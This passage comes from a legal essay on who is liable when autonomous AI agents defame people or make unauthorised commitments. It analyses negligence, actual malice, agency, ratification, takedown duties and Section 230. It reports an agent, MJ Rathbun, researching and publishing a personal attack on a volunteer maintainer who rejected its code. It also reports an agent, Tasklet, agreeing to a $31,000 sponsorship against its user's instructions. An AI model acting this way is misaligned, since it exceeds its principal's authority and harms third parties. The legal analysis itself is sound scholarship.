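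An operator whose agent works as a distributor, forwarding customers' reviews or reposting other people's articles unchanged, has a fair claim to the exception. The claim weakens if the agent summarises them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) describes two libel suits over AI output, by its count the eighth and ninth in the US. The plaintiffs say that summaries of published documents overstated the allegations in those documents. If an agent posted such a summary, no third person would have published the overstatement before.

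### Negligence towards a private person

If the operator is an ordinary publisher, the case depends on fault. *Gertz v. Robert Welch* lets states choose how much fault a private person must prove, and most have chosen negligence. In *Denny v. Mertz*, for instance, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required a shareholder trying to oust a company's management to prove that the publisher of *Business Week* had been negligent in printing a libel about him.

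Under Tennessee law, as the Delaware Superior Court quotes it in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a plaintiff can succeed by proving "negligence in failing to ascertain the truth of the statement". An operator who tells the court they never read a post admits that they failed to ascertain whether it was true, and they still need a reason why that failure was acceptable.

An operator could defend itself by arguing that a model from a leading company deserves the same trust as a reputable news agency. US courts generally excuse a newspaper that reprints a story from such an agency without knowing, or having reason to suspect, that the story is false. Many news sites publish agency stories automatically, so the excuse can cover text that nobody at the newspaper has read.

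The comparison with a news agency is weak for posts about people. A news agency employs reporters and editors who are supposed to check its stories, and the injured person can sue the agency. Model companies warn their users that the output may be false. An operator who relied on a model for arithmetic or a summary of a software manual would have a better argument than one who relied on it for claims about a stranger's conduct.

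Where the case is tried can also change the result. Since 2020, New York has required even private plaintiffs to prove actual malice when they sue over a public statement on an issue of public interest. A dispute about whether AI agents may contribute to free software could well qualify, which would give the operator the protection that other states reserve for statements about public figures.

Under *Gertz*, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence over a statement on a matter of public concern can recover only for actual injury, which includes damage to reputation and mental anguish as well as lost money. Presumed damages, which need no proof of injury, and punitive damages require actual malice. An operator who loses a case over a post it did not read will usually owe neither.

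### When reading a post is worth the cost

Judge Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it can be expected to prevent, gives a rough idea of when failing to read is negligent. Suppose that reviewing a post costs the operator $1, that a defamatory post causes a loss of $20,000, and that a reviewer catches half of the defamatory posts. These figures are only illustrative. If p is the share of the agent's posts that are defamatory, reviewing one post prevents an expected loss of

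p × ½ × $20,000 = $10,000p.

Review is worth its cost when $10,000p is more than $1, or when more than one post in 10,000 is defamatory. An agent that writes 30 posts a day takes about eleven months to write 10,000, so review would pay if the agent defamed somebody about once a year.

The loss in the formula falls on other people. Negligence law gives the stranger's $20,000 the same weight as the hobbyist's own money, even if the hobbyist feels that $30 a day is far too much to spend on an experiment. A hobbyist who cannot afford the review can run an agent that posts less.

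Operators can also choose which posts to read. Suppose an agent defames somebody once in 20,000 posts, too rarely to justify reading them all. If only one post in 20 discusses a named person, and all the defamatory posts are among those, then one in 1,000 of the posts about people is defamatory. Reading a post about a person costs $1 and prevents an expected loss of $10. An operator who could easily have filtered for names would struggle to defend reading nothing.

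The same arithmetic limits how carefully operators have to read. Suppose a full check of a post against its sources costs $10 and catches 80% of defamatory posts. That is $9 more than a quick reading, and it catches another 30% of defamatory posts, so the extra $9 is worth spending only if more than about one post in 670 is defamatory. For the agent above, a quick reading of posts about people is worthwhile, but a full check of each one is not. If the quick reading turns up an accusation of bribery, that post is much more likely to be defamatory, and the full check becomes reasonable.

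Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents defame people, and the rate surely varies with the model and its instructions. A plaintiff would therefore need expert evidence or examples from the agent's other posts to estimate the rate. Juries seldom do these calculations explicitly, but lawyers on both sides can use them to argue about whether a precaution was reasonable.

A plaintiff must also prove that review would more likely than not have stopped this particular post. If reviewers catch exactly half of all defamatory posts, that average does not meet the standard. The plaintiff would do better to rely on the post itself. Almost anyone would notice a long personal attack on a named volunteer, but a reviewer could easily miss a summary that presents an allegation as a finding.

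### Public figures and actual malice

Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. Actual malice means knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Publishing without looking is not enough to count as reckless, although the ordinary meaning of the word suggests it would be.

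Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), failing to review a post is not enough to make an operator reckless about its truth. Phil St. Amant, a candidate for office in Louisiana, went on television and read out another man's false accusations against a deputy sheriff, Herman Thompson, without checking them. The Supreme Court held that to prove recklessness, a plaintiff must show that the defendant "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth, even if a reasonable person would have investigated before publishing. St. Amant at least knew what the accusations were, but an operator who has not seen a post can hardly have doubts about what it says.

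The Court admitted that its test could be said to put "a premium on ignorance". It accepted this because people might not criticise officials at all if they feared having to prove in court that they had been careful. The test gives operators a strong reason not to read what their agents write. An operator who skims an agent's draft, feels uneasy and posts it anyway may be liable if it defames a senator, but probably would not be if they had let the agent post it unread.

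In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court said that failure to investigate does not prove actual malice by itself, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of it. An Ohio newspaper had reported a woman's claim that Daniel Connaughton, a candidate for judge, offered her and her sister rewards for helping to discredit his opponent. The newspaper did not interview the sister, who could have confirmed or denied the story, and nobody there listened to a recording that Connaughton had supplied. The Court upheld the verdict against the newspaper.

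A plaintiff could argue that MJ Rathbun's operator also avoided the truth by telling the agent to respond without asking. But the newspaper knew of a specific accusation and recording, and the jury could infer that it feared what the recording would show. The operator's instruction looks more like a wish to save time. The plaintiff's argument would be stronger if messages showed that the operator expected the agent to invent things about people and stopped reading so they could deny knowing about it.

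Two cases about radio phone-in programmes are closer to a system that publishes without a check. In *Adams v. Frontier Broadcasting* (1976), a caller falsely said that a former Wyoming official had lost his post for dishonesty, and the station had no delay device to let it cut the call. The Wyoming Supreme Court held that operating without one was not reckless disregard for the truth. A Louisiana appeal court had taken the opposite view in *Snowden v. Pearl River Broadcasting* (1971), where a station invited anonymous callers to speak freely and some linked local people to drugs. *Adams* fits the *St. Amant* test better, because that test concerns doubts about the truth, not the quality of the precautions.

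A person can act with actual malice over a model's mistakes by knowing that the program keeps making a certain false statement and letting it continue. Robby Starbuck makes that kind of claim when he says that Google ignored his warnings. Early in Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI, Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* listed as a possible defence that a model's errors do not result from human choice and so cannot meet the standard. That defence is too broad, because it would also excuse people who knew about the errors. An operator who knew that most of an agent's stories about politicians were invented, and kept publishing them unread, would have serious doubts about each new one. An operator who knows only that models sometimes make mistakes has much less reason to doubt a particular story.

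### Whose knowledge counts

In an organisation, many people's knowledge might matter. The Supreme Court addressed this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which also introduced the actual malice rule. L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over a civil rights advertisement that contained several errors. Earlier stories in the newspaper's files contradicted parts of the advertisement, but the staff who accepted it had not looked them up. The Court held that having the stories on file did not prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the necessary state of mind themselves. The Delaware Superior Court applied the same rule to Google, and said that Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice by individuals there.

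If an individual runs an agent alone, only that person's state of mind can count. In a company, the plaintiff would look for whoever controlled the agent's publishing, and would gain little from showing that an engineer in another department knew the agent was unreliable.

*Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974) offers plaintiffs a way around this. After Margaret Cantrell's husband died in a bridge collapse, a newspaper reporter visited her home while she was out, then wrote as though he had met her, even describing her expression. She sued for false light, a privacy claim over a highly offensive and misleading portrayal. The judge told the jury that liability required knowing or reckless falsehood. Although there was no evidence that the publisher knew of the inaccuracies, the Supreme Court held it liable because the reporter knew of them and had written the article as part of his job.

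The publisher in *Cantrell* knew almost as little as an operator who never reads a post. It was liable because an employee knew that the article was false, and vicarious liability made the publisher responsible for his wrong. If an AI agent writes the same article, the description is still false, but nobody has lied. The law can attribute the act of writing to the operator, but actual malice requires a state of mind that the operator, the only person involved, does not have.

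A plaintiff might answer that the agent had the true facts in its files. MJ Rathbun had searched Scott Shambaugh's public record before writing about him, so parts of that record may have been on the operator's machine. Under *Sullivan*, this is probably not enough, because the *Times* also had the true facts on file. The plaintiff could reply that the agent, unlike a newspaper's archive, both held the facts and wrote the attack, as the reporter did. To accept this argument, a court would need a test for when software knows something, which US defamation law does not have.

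Delaware's draft law on companies run by AI agents would supply a test for fault through its presumption about what the company knows. But this would probably do little to help a public figure suing for defamation, because the First Amendment requires proof that somebody actually knew the statement was false or doubted its truth, and a state cannot replace that proof with a presumption.

### A coach's case in Tennessee

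Satterfield (2026), in *When AI defames, is a human to blame?*, describes a University of Tennessee coach's defamation case as a test of AI-generated content. The case's value as a precedent for operators depends on who published the content and whether they had read it. Someone who copies a chatbot's false story onto a website is an ordinary republisher under section 578 and could have read the story first. If an unattended agent posted it, the defendant could argue ignorance, as described above.

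The coach's status matters as much. The Digital Media Law Project's *Proving Fault* counts film stars, elite professional athletes and the heads of major companies as public figures for all purposes, while others become public figures only in relation to a particular controversy. In *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967), the Supreme Court treated Wally Butts, the athletic director and former football coach at the University of Georgia, as a public figure after a magazine accused him of helping to fix a game. Butts still won, because the editors knew how serious the accusation was and that their source was on probation over bad cheques, yet skipped obvious checks.

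A well-known coach suing over an unread post would have no such evidence about the editors, because the post would have had no editors. A coach in a less prominent sport might count as a private person and, under Tennessee's test, would need to prove only negligence in failing to find out the truth.

### Australia and England

Much of this argument does not apply in countries where the plaintiff does not have to prove fault. Australia's leading case on publication is the High Court's *Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd v Voller* (2021). Three media companies had posted news stories about Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee in the Northern Territory, on their Facebook pages. Voller sued the companies over some of the comments that members of the public wrote under the stories. The companies argued that they could not have published comments they had not intended to communicate.

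Five of the seven judges rejected this. Three of them wrote, "All that is required is a voluntary act of participation in its communication." The companies had set up the pages and encouraged comments, which brought them readers and advertising revenue, so they were publishers whether or not they knew what the comments said. The court decided only that the companies were publishers, not whether they had a defence.

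An older case that the judges discussed, *Webb v Bloch* (1928), resembles an unread agent post even more closely. Members of a committee agreed to have a solicitor write and send out a circular. Some did not know what it said, but the court found that each of them had published it. An operator who tells an agent to write a blog has likewise commissioned the text and left the writing and sending to the agent.

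Australian law protects innocent distributors, under a defence that began with English newspaper sellers in 1885. The defendant has to show that it didn't know about the defamatory material and that it took reasonable care. In *Vizetelly v Mudie's Select Library* (1900), a lending library lost after missing the publisher's notices asking for a libellous book back. One of its directors had told the court that it was cheaper to risk an occasional lawsuit than to employ someone to read the books. In 2024 New South Wales added a defence for those who run online services, but it excludes the author, originator or poster of the material. An operator whose agent writes and posts its own text would probably count as one of these.

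English law also holds a main publisher liable without proof of carelessness. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic story about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones misbehaving in France. The paper said it had invented the name, but a real barrister of that name sued and kept his £1,750 award on appeal. A model that invents a scandal and attaches it to a real name causes much the same injury, and under the *Hulton* rule it would not matter that nobody intended it.

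An English operator's best hope is section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996. It protects people who were not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. The Act defines "publisher" as a commercial publisher, so a hobbyist is not one. The hobbyist might also argue that the software was the author. But the Act treats anyone with responsibility for the content, or for the decision to publish it, as an editor, and an operator who decides in advance to publish everything has arguably made that decision. An operator who was not an editor would still have to prove that they took reasonable care even though they did not read the posts.

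In both countries, the defendant normally has to prove that a defamatory statement is true, so an operator would have to defend claims about a stranger that they had never examined. English claimants must still show serious harm to their reputation. A foreign judgment may have little effect against an American hobbyist, because the federal SPEECH Act of 2010 stops US courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected speech as well as US law does or the defendant would also have lost in a US court.

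### MJ Rathbun with a private and a public target

Shambaugh was probably a private person when the agent attacked him. The operator could argue that Shambaugh helped run a widely used library and had entered a public controversy about AI contributions. But closing a pull request is routine work for a maintainer, and the dissident shareholder in *Denny v. Mertz* still counted as a private person despite campaigning against a company's managers. The attention Shambaugh received afterwards would not change this, because the Supreme Court said in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot create their own defence by making the plaintiff famous.

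As a private person in a state with the usual rule, Shambaugh would have a reasonable case on negligence, because the operator supervised the agent poorly and could have read the post with little effort. It would be a weak defense that the operator could not have known which details about Shambaugh were false, since a careful reader would have held back the whole post on seeing that it attacked a named volunteer. The operator might do better to argue that such agents were new in February 2026. Shambaugh would also have to identify false statements of fact among the opinions and prove actual injury.

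Suppose the agent had written the same post about a state governor who wanted to ban AI agents from public software projects. The same evidence of poor supervision would no longer be enough, because the governor would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the operator knew the post was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The instructions to hold strong opinions and resist bullying suggest that the operator was willing to offend people, but not that the operator doubted what the agent would say about them. If the operator had not read the post, the governor would very probably lose.

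The governor's best option would be to disprove the operator's account. Shambaugh himself put the probability that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%. The operator's messages to the agent could show that the operator had seen a draft, supplied the false story, or learned that earlier posts were invented. Without such messages, the governor could not hold the operator liable for the post as it first appeared.

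## Was the post authorised, before or after it appeared?

A plaintiff who cannot prove what an operator knew when a post went online can still try to show that the operator authorised it in advance, approved it later, or left it up after learning that it was false. Under section 7.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal is liable for conduct it authorised or ratified if that conduct would have been a tort had the principal done it. The plaintiff does not have to show that the legal agent committed a wrong, which helps when the agent is software that cannot commit one. But a court would first have to treat the software like a legal agent, and the plaintiff would still have to prove fault regarding the truth of the post.

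### What an instruction to blog allows

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes when it acts, not on the principal's unspoken wishes or later regrets. A court cannot examine the beliefs of software, so it would probably ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have understood.

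Instructions rarely mention every step, so a legal agent's actual authority includes implied authority to do whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. In Riedl and Desai's earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a principal asks a legal agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a courier, so the legal agent may choose one. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the legal agent spends $150, the legal agent may have to pay the extra $50.

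MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to blog often about its work. That instruction covers a post reporting that a maintainer, Shambaugh, had rejected a fix, and probably one arguing that he was wrong, since the persona file called for strong opinions. It less clearly covers claims about his character, and invented facts are harder still to justify. The operator could cite the file's ban on being obnoxious to argue that these were unauthorised, but Shambaugh could point to the line that made everything else "fair game" and to the standing reply that told the agent to respond without asking.

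Whether the post was authorised depends largely on how a court describes it. The operator authorised "a post about a rejected pull request" but not "false statements about a volunteer". The narrower description would excuse almost every principal, because hardly anyone tells an assistant to write falsehoods. The broader one would make the operator responsible for anything the agent put on the blog, including things no reasonable assistant would have thought the operator wanted.

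Past conduct can help a court decide whether the operator authorised a post. Deborah DeMott, a Duke law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, writes that it treats a legal agent's reading of its instructions as more reasonable if the principal knew of similar acts and did not object (DeMott, in *Ratification*). MJ Rathbun's operator had asked for a blog because it was easier to read than messages, so the operator may well have read some of it. If earlier posts had criticised maintainers by name and the operator had not objected, the attack would look more like something the operator had authorised.

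### The Davos sponsorship

The idea of authority is easier to apply to a promise of money than to a post. *AI agents* (2026), The Star's reprint of a March 2026 New York Times article, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco startup, tried to get a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business leaders and policymakers in Davos. One January evening he asked an AI agent to arrange the speech, then went to bed. The agent found people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against Heyneman's instructions, to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000.

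Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend. The agent was Tasklet, made by the startup Shortwave. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News (*AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*) that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Neither outlet printed the prompt.

A request for a speaking slot might imply authority to pay a modest registration fee, but it is hard to read as permission to commit the founder of a tiny company to spending $31,000. The agent therefore probably had no actual authority for the sponsorship.

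The organisers would do better to argue apparent authority, which depends on what they reasonably believed because of something Heyneman had done. The agent's own assurances would not be enough. A Texas appeal court explained in *Panamerican Operating, Inc. v. Maud Smith Estate* that a principal can create apparent authority by failing to take ordinary care and so giving the legal agent the outward signs of authority. Letting software negotiate overnight in one's name might qualify. But the court also asks what a reasonably prudent outsider would have done to check, and such a person might want more than text messages before relying on a $31,000 promise from an unknown startup.

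If the organisers' belief was reasonable, Heyneman's instructions to the agent would not protect him. *Agency reimagined* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Thomson Geer, explains that internal limits on authority are irrelevant unless the business has told outsiders about them. Swiss law might govern this deal, but the principle is common. It places the risk of a misunderstanding on the principal, who chose the legal agent and could have announced the limits.

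A harmful public statement is a harder case than a contract. A court can refuse to enforce an unauthorised contract, which leaves both sides roughly where they started, but it cannot make readers forget an accusation. The businessman could also have asked Heyneman to confirm the deal, whereas Shambaugh had no dealings with the operator and no chance to check anything. Apparent authority mainly protects people who rely on a legal agent's power to act, which Shambaugh did not do.

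Riedl and Desai describe two further protections for outsiders that disappear when the agent is software. A legal agent who conceals that it has a principal is personally liable on the contract. A legal agent also implicitly promises that it has authority, so an outsider who loses money because the agent had none can sue it. In online shopping, Riedl and Desai expect account checks and reversible card payments to provide much of this protection. They accept that these safeguards can come too late if an agent makes promises before it reaches a payment system, as Heyneman's did. Publishing a blog post doesn't involve a payment system, so these safeguards would not apply to it.

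They therefore want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent, and suggest that courts may hold developers liable for concealing it. With disclosure, Shambaugh would have known whom to sue, though the attack on him would have been no less harmful.

### Detours and frolics

An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden the act, provided the employee was doing the job. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart went out of his way to visit a friend and knocked down a pedestrian. Baron Parke, the judge, told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian. Section 7.07 of the Restatement makes much the same distinction.

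By this standard, the attack on Shambaugh looks like a detour. It concerned a fix that the agent had submitted as part of its task, and it appeared on the blog the operator had requested. The account also remained active for about 51 hours afterwards, which resembles an employee returning to work after an errand. Attacks on politicians who had nothing to do with software would have been closer to a frolic.

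### Yao's questions for the log

In *Acting with AI*, the Stanford researcher Yao (2026) proposes using an agent's log, the timestamped record of instructions, outputs and tool use, to find where the agent departed from its task. Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity, in which people intend a goal together, make plans that fit together and adjust to each other. Yao does not think software shares plans in this sense, but it behaves as though it does. People therefore trust it, and harm can follow when its actions diverge from what the user intended.

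Yao distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In **pure tool use**, a person controls each step, as with a calculator. Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In **collaborative planning**, either the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent recommends something and the person carries it out. Heyneman's request is an example of a person setting the goal. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, followed the agent's recommendation.
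- In **autonomous drift**, the agent changes its goals or acts without checking with the user. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm without any instruction to do so.

A single incident can involve more than one type, so Yao proposes that courts classify the harmful step by using the log to answer four questions. The answers for the two cases below are partly inferred because neither full log is public.

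| Question | Davos sponsorship | Attack on Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person set an overall goal? | Yes, a speaking slot | Yes, fixing bugs, answering comments and blogging |
| Do recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step? | Probably, since the sponsorship was a way to get the slot | Arguably, since the agent linked the post in the rejected pull request |
| Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and permissions? | It could negotiate, but the payment went against instructions | It could publish, but permission for a personal attack is doubtful |
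| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes, a large financial commitment | Yes, a public attack on a third party |

If the log connects the goal to an unauthorised step, Yao treats the step as the agent's chosen means and compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. That person specifies the result, leaves the method to the contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs. If the log shows no connection, or the agent pursued an unapproved new aim, Yao treats the step as a frolic. The user's vicarious liability then ends, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. The question about high-risk boundaries determines whether the agent should have asked first, but not the type of interaction.

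In the Davos case, Yao would hold the toolmaker responsible if its product could agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Yao would hold it less responsible if Heyneman had knowingly given the agent broad power to make contracts. Yao divides the Shambaugh case into stages. The operator delegated a lawful task, the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack, and it then published the attack without confirmation.

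However, Yao's own questions may not support the finding of drift. The agent's log records the rejection, then the research, the post and the link in the pull request. The attack was a bad way of doing its job if the agent was still trying to get its code accepted, but if it was retaliating, it had acquired a new aim. The log is weak evidence of the agent's reasons, so it is hard to tell which happened.

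The answer affects whom Shambaugh can sue. If the attack was a frolic, he loses a doubtful vicarious claim against the operator and gains a product liability claim against the developer. That second claim might fail, because US product liability law generally does not compensate for harm to reputation. Yao's approach works better for physical injuries.

### Operators who supervise least

The contractor comparison also seems to favour operators who neglect their agents, which is the danger Kolt saw in making liability depend on control. An operator who corrects an agent's drafts looks like an employer and risks vicarious liability, while one who writes "blog about your work" and goes away for a month looks like someone who hired a contractor.

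In the Shambaugh case, Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. An informed choice to let an agent run unattended could increase the operator's share of the fault. But Yao says that a user's permission to "send replies autonomously" does not excuse a design that lets the agent invent accusations, so the developer would still bear much of the responsibility.

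Existing law offers a better answer in section 7.07, which defines an employee as someone whose principal "controls or has the right to control" how the work is done. The right is enough, even if the principal never uses it. MJ Rathbun's operator could rewrite the agent's instructions, remove its credentials or switch it off at any time, which is far more control than a homeowner has over a plumber. An operator who goes away for a month still has that right.

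People who hire contractors also remain liable for their own carelessness. In 2000 a federal court in California held that *Rolling Stone* was not vicariously liable for what Stephen Glass, a freelance writer, knew about the falsehoods in his article. But the magazine was still the article's publisher, and its own state of mind mattered. Similarly, calling an AI agent a contractor would not affect a negligence claim against the operator for failing to supervise it.

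Another difficulty with shifting liability away from MJ Rathbun's operator in the Shambaugh case is that the operator was also the deployer. Yao would shift liability to the "developer or deployer" who gave the agent its unchecked powers. In the Davos case, that points to the company that supplied Tasklet. If records are missing, Yao would also let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging, which on a hobbyist's own machine is largely the hobbyist.

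Under Riedl and Desai's account of implied authority, a principal who leaves the choice of courier open has authorised any reasonable choice. Yao's contractor comparison, by contrast, implies that a user who leaves the means open has not adopted whatever the agent chooses. Implied authority gives the more sensible result for ordinary steps, since someone who asks for overnight delivery should pay the courier. It can also excuse the principal when a step is wildly out of proportion, as Heyneman's sponsorship was. A court can therefore protect users from surprising commitments without treating every unsupervised agent as a contractor.

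### Approval after the event

If the operator did not authorise the attack in advance, Shambaugh could argue that they ratified it afterwards. DeMott explains that US law often uses ratification to hold a principal liable for a legal agent's wrongs, whereas many other legal systems use it only for contracts. Because ratification makes an act count as authorised from the start, courts require clear consent to that particular act. *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act, made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

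In *Siener v. Zeff* (2008), a Colorado case that DeMott discusses, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission and stole the money. The client recovered the same amount from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by doing so, but the court held that the facts needed further investigation before it could reach that conclusion. A person can deal with the consequences of an unauthorised act without approving it.

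Silence usually does not count as approval either. DeMott identifies exceptions, such as when past dealings would lead an outsider to expect an objection, or when the principal knowingly keeps a benefit from the act. Neither fits MJ Rathbun's operator well. Readers did not know who the operator was, so they could not have inferred anything from their silence. The operator got material for a "social experiment", but calling that a benefit of the attack in particular would be a stretch.

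The agent may also not have been acting for the operator at all. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* summarises a case in which the plaintiff claimed that five companies had ratified an unlawful text message sent by a marketing firm. The court rejected the claim because the firm was not the companies' legal agent and had not claimed to be. MJ Rathbun wrote under its own name and said it had deployed itself, but Shambaugh could argue that it was doing work the operator had assigned.

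The operator let the agent keep running for six days after the attack. This suggests that they still wanted the agent, but not that they approved of the post. Their only known response to the bad reception, "you should act more professional", reads more like a mild rebuke than approval. It did not withdraw the agent's permission to blog, though, which might have mattered if the agent had published a second attack.

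Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a principal who approves an act while aware that they do not know the facts can still be bound by the approval. If the operator had told the agent "good work, keep it up" after hearing about the reaction, saying that they never read the post might not have protected them. But there is no sign of such a message, and without any approval, the ratification argument probably fails on the known facts.

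### Leaving the post online

A plaintiff can also argue that the operator should have taken the post down. Section 577(2) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes a person liable for continued publication if they intentionally and unreasonably fail to remove defamatory matter that they know is on property they possess or control. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), someone had written on the toilet wall of a California bar that a married woman was available for sex. Her husband phoned and asked the bartender to remove the message, but it was still there later that evening. The appeal court held that a jury could find the bar's owners liable.

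Volokh (2021), in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels*, argues that the rule should also apply to people's own online posts. He reasons that if a bar can be liable for a stranger's graffiti, an author should be liable for leaving up their own accusation after learning it is false. Under his version, the injured person would have to alert the author, who would then have to promptly remove the post or prominently correct it, if able to. Authors would not have to monitor old posts. For a private plaintiff, it would be enough that the author should reasonably have recognised the error.

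One of his authorities, *Cornelius v. Deluca* (2010), is close to the case of an AI agent. A federal court in Idaho suggested that a defendant could be liable for keeping up a post after learning that its agent had published it and unreasonably failing to take steps to remove it. That agent was an agent in the legal sense, but the duty to remove concerns the defendant's own knowledge and control, so software would not need legal status for the duty to apply.

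Other courts have refused to impose such a duty, mainly because of the single publication rule. Under this rule, a book, broadcast or web page counts as one publication, no matter how many people see it, and the time limit for suing starts when it first appears. Some courts conclude that the publisher's state of mind matters only at that moment. In *Rainbow v. WPIX* (2020), a New York television station had published an online article that confused a teacher with someone who shared her surname. She lost even though the station left the article up for nearly seven months after she asked for a retraction.

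Abrazado (2025), a New Jersey litigator, defends this result in *You Can't Unring the Bell*, arguing that plaintiffs can already recover in one lawsuit for all the harm a post causes while it remains online, so the law doesn't need a separate duty to remove it. In exchange, plaintiffs face a short time limit for suing and, in some cases, demanding standards of fault. Someone who wants the post taken down can ask a court for an order. Public Citizen's *Is there a duty to reconsider a report*, a reply to an earlier version of Volokh's argument, also argues that the legal authority for a duty to remove is overstated.

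Abrazado's answer works only for plaintiffs who can prove the publisher was at fault when the post first appeared. Volokh replies that a claim is incomplete until every element is present, so a publisher who becomes at fault later can be liable from then on. He would still count the time limit from the first posting to prevent endless lawsuits. This seems the better reading of a rule designed to stop people from suing repeatedly over the same words, but a court might not accept it.

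The dispute matters most for people who would otherwise have no claim because nobody read the post before it appeared. Under Volokh's approach, a governor who cannot prove that an operator doubted a post before publication could send the operator evidence that it is false. An operator who believes the evidence and leaves the post up then has actual malice. The contractor whom the retired engineer's agent accused of bribery could likewise alert the engineer, who could then be liable for leaving the post up even if she had taken reasonable care until then.

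For MJ Rathbun's six days, the removal argument is stronger than the ratification argument because it does not require approval. The operator controlled the website through the agent's accounts, although GitHub hosted it, and could have deleted the post in minutes. The argument is weakest on knowledge, because section 577(2) requires knowledge of the defamatory material and imposes no duty to look for it. The operator heard that the post was badly received, but an accurate post can also be badly received.

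It is also uncertain how quickly an operator must act. Many states limit damages if a publisher retracts a story soon after a complaint, and Volokh suggests using those deadlines as a guide. They range from 48 hours in Ohio to 21 days in California and 30 in Texas, so six days would be too slow in some states and acceptable in others. But these deadlines give journalists time to recheck their sources, and an operator who never checked anything has less to reconsider. The bar owners in *Hellar* had only a few hours.

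Shambaugh also had no address for complaints. He could leave a comment on GitHub for the agent to read, but the operator had told the agent to handle comments itself. If only a message that reaches the operator counts as notice, an operator can avoid the duty by staying anonymous and letting the agent answer complaints. A court could treat that arrangement as deliberate avoidance, though it would need evidence that the operator expected complaints about false statements.

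By the time the operator came forward, they knew enough about Shambaugh's complaint to apologise for any harm. Leaving the attack online without a correction after that would be much harder to excuse than leaving it up during the previous six days.

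## What the hosting site owes the person harmed

GitHub hosted the website of the agent, MJ Rathbun, and could have removed its attack on Shambaugh at any time. The agent's operator could also have taken the attack down, but GitHub, unlike the operator, was easy to find and able to pay damages. Under US law, however, GitHub almost certainly owed Shambaugh nothing, even if he had told it exactly which statements were false, because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996.

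### The wording of Section 230

The key clause covers any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", which includes websites, forums and the people who post on them. A court may not treat them as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". The act defines a content provider as any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A website can therefore be protected for its users' posts but not for text it helped to create. The act's exceptions include federal crimes and intellectual property, but not defamation.

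Congress was responding to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages because it moderated them. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing would have been safer from liability. Congress wanted services to be able to moderate without becoming liable for whatever they missed.

The first federal appeals court to interpret the clause read it broadly. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL removed the advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was liable at least as a distributor once it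 knew about them. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protects it even after a complaint. If a complaint could make services liable, the court reasoned, they would delete whatever anyone complained about because that would be easier than investigating.

### GitHub and the missing person

GitHub stored and displayed a page from somebody else's account and wrote none of it. A model composed the page, but that makes little difference. Villanueva (2026) writes in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that a platform's case for immunity is strongest when a user makes something with an outside AI tool and then posts it. Shambaugh could not avoid this immunity by calling his claim something other than defamation. In an October 2025 Delaware case, the court applied Section 230 to claims of negligence, failure to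 warn and design defect because a third party had created all the content (Technology & Marketing Law Blog, *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon*).

Shambaugh could still object that GitHub needs "another" content provider, which by definition has to be a person or entity. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that AI has no legal personhood, and that Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting it. In statutes, "entity" usually means an organisation, such as a company, though the word might sound broad enough to include software. If the agent were the only author, GitHub would have no other provider to name.

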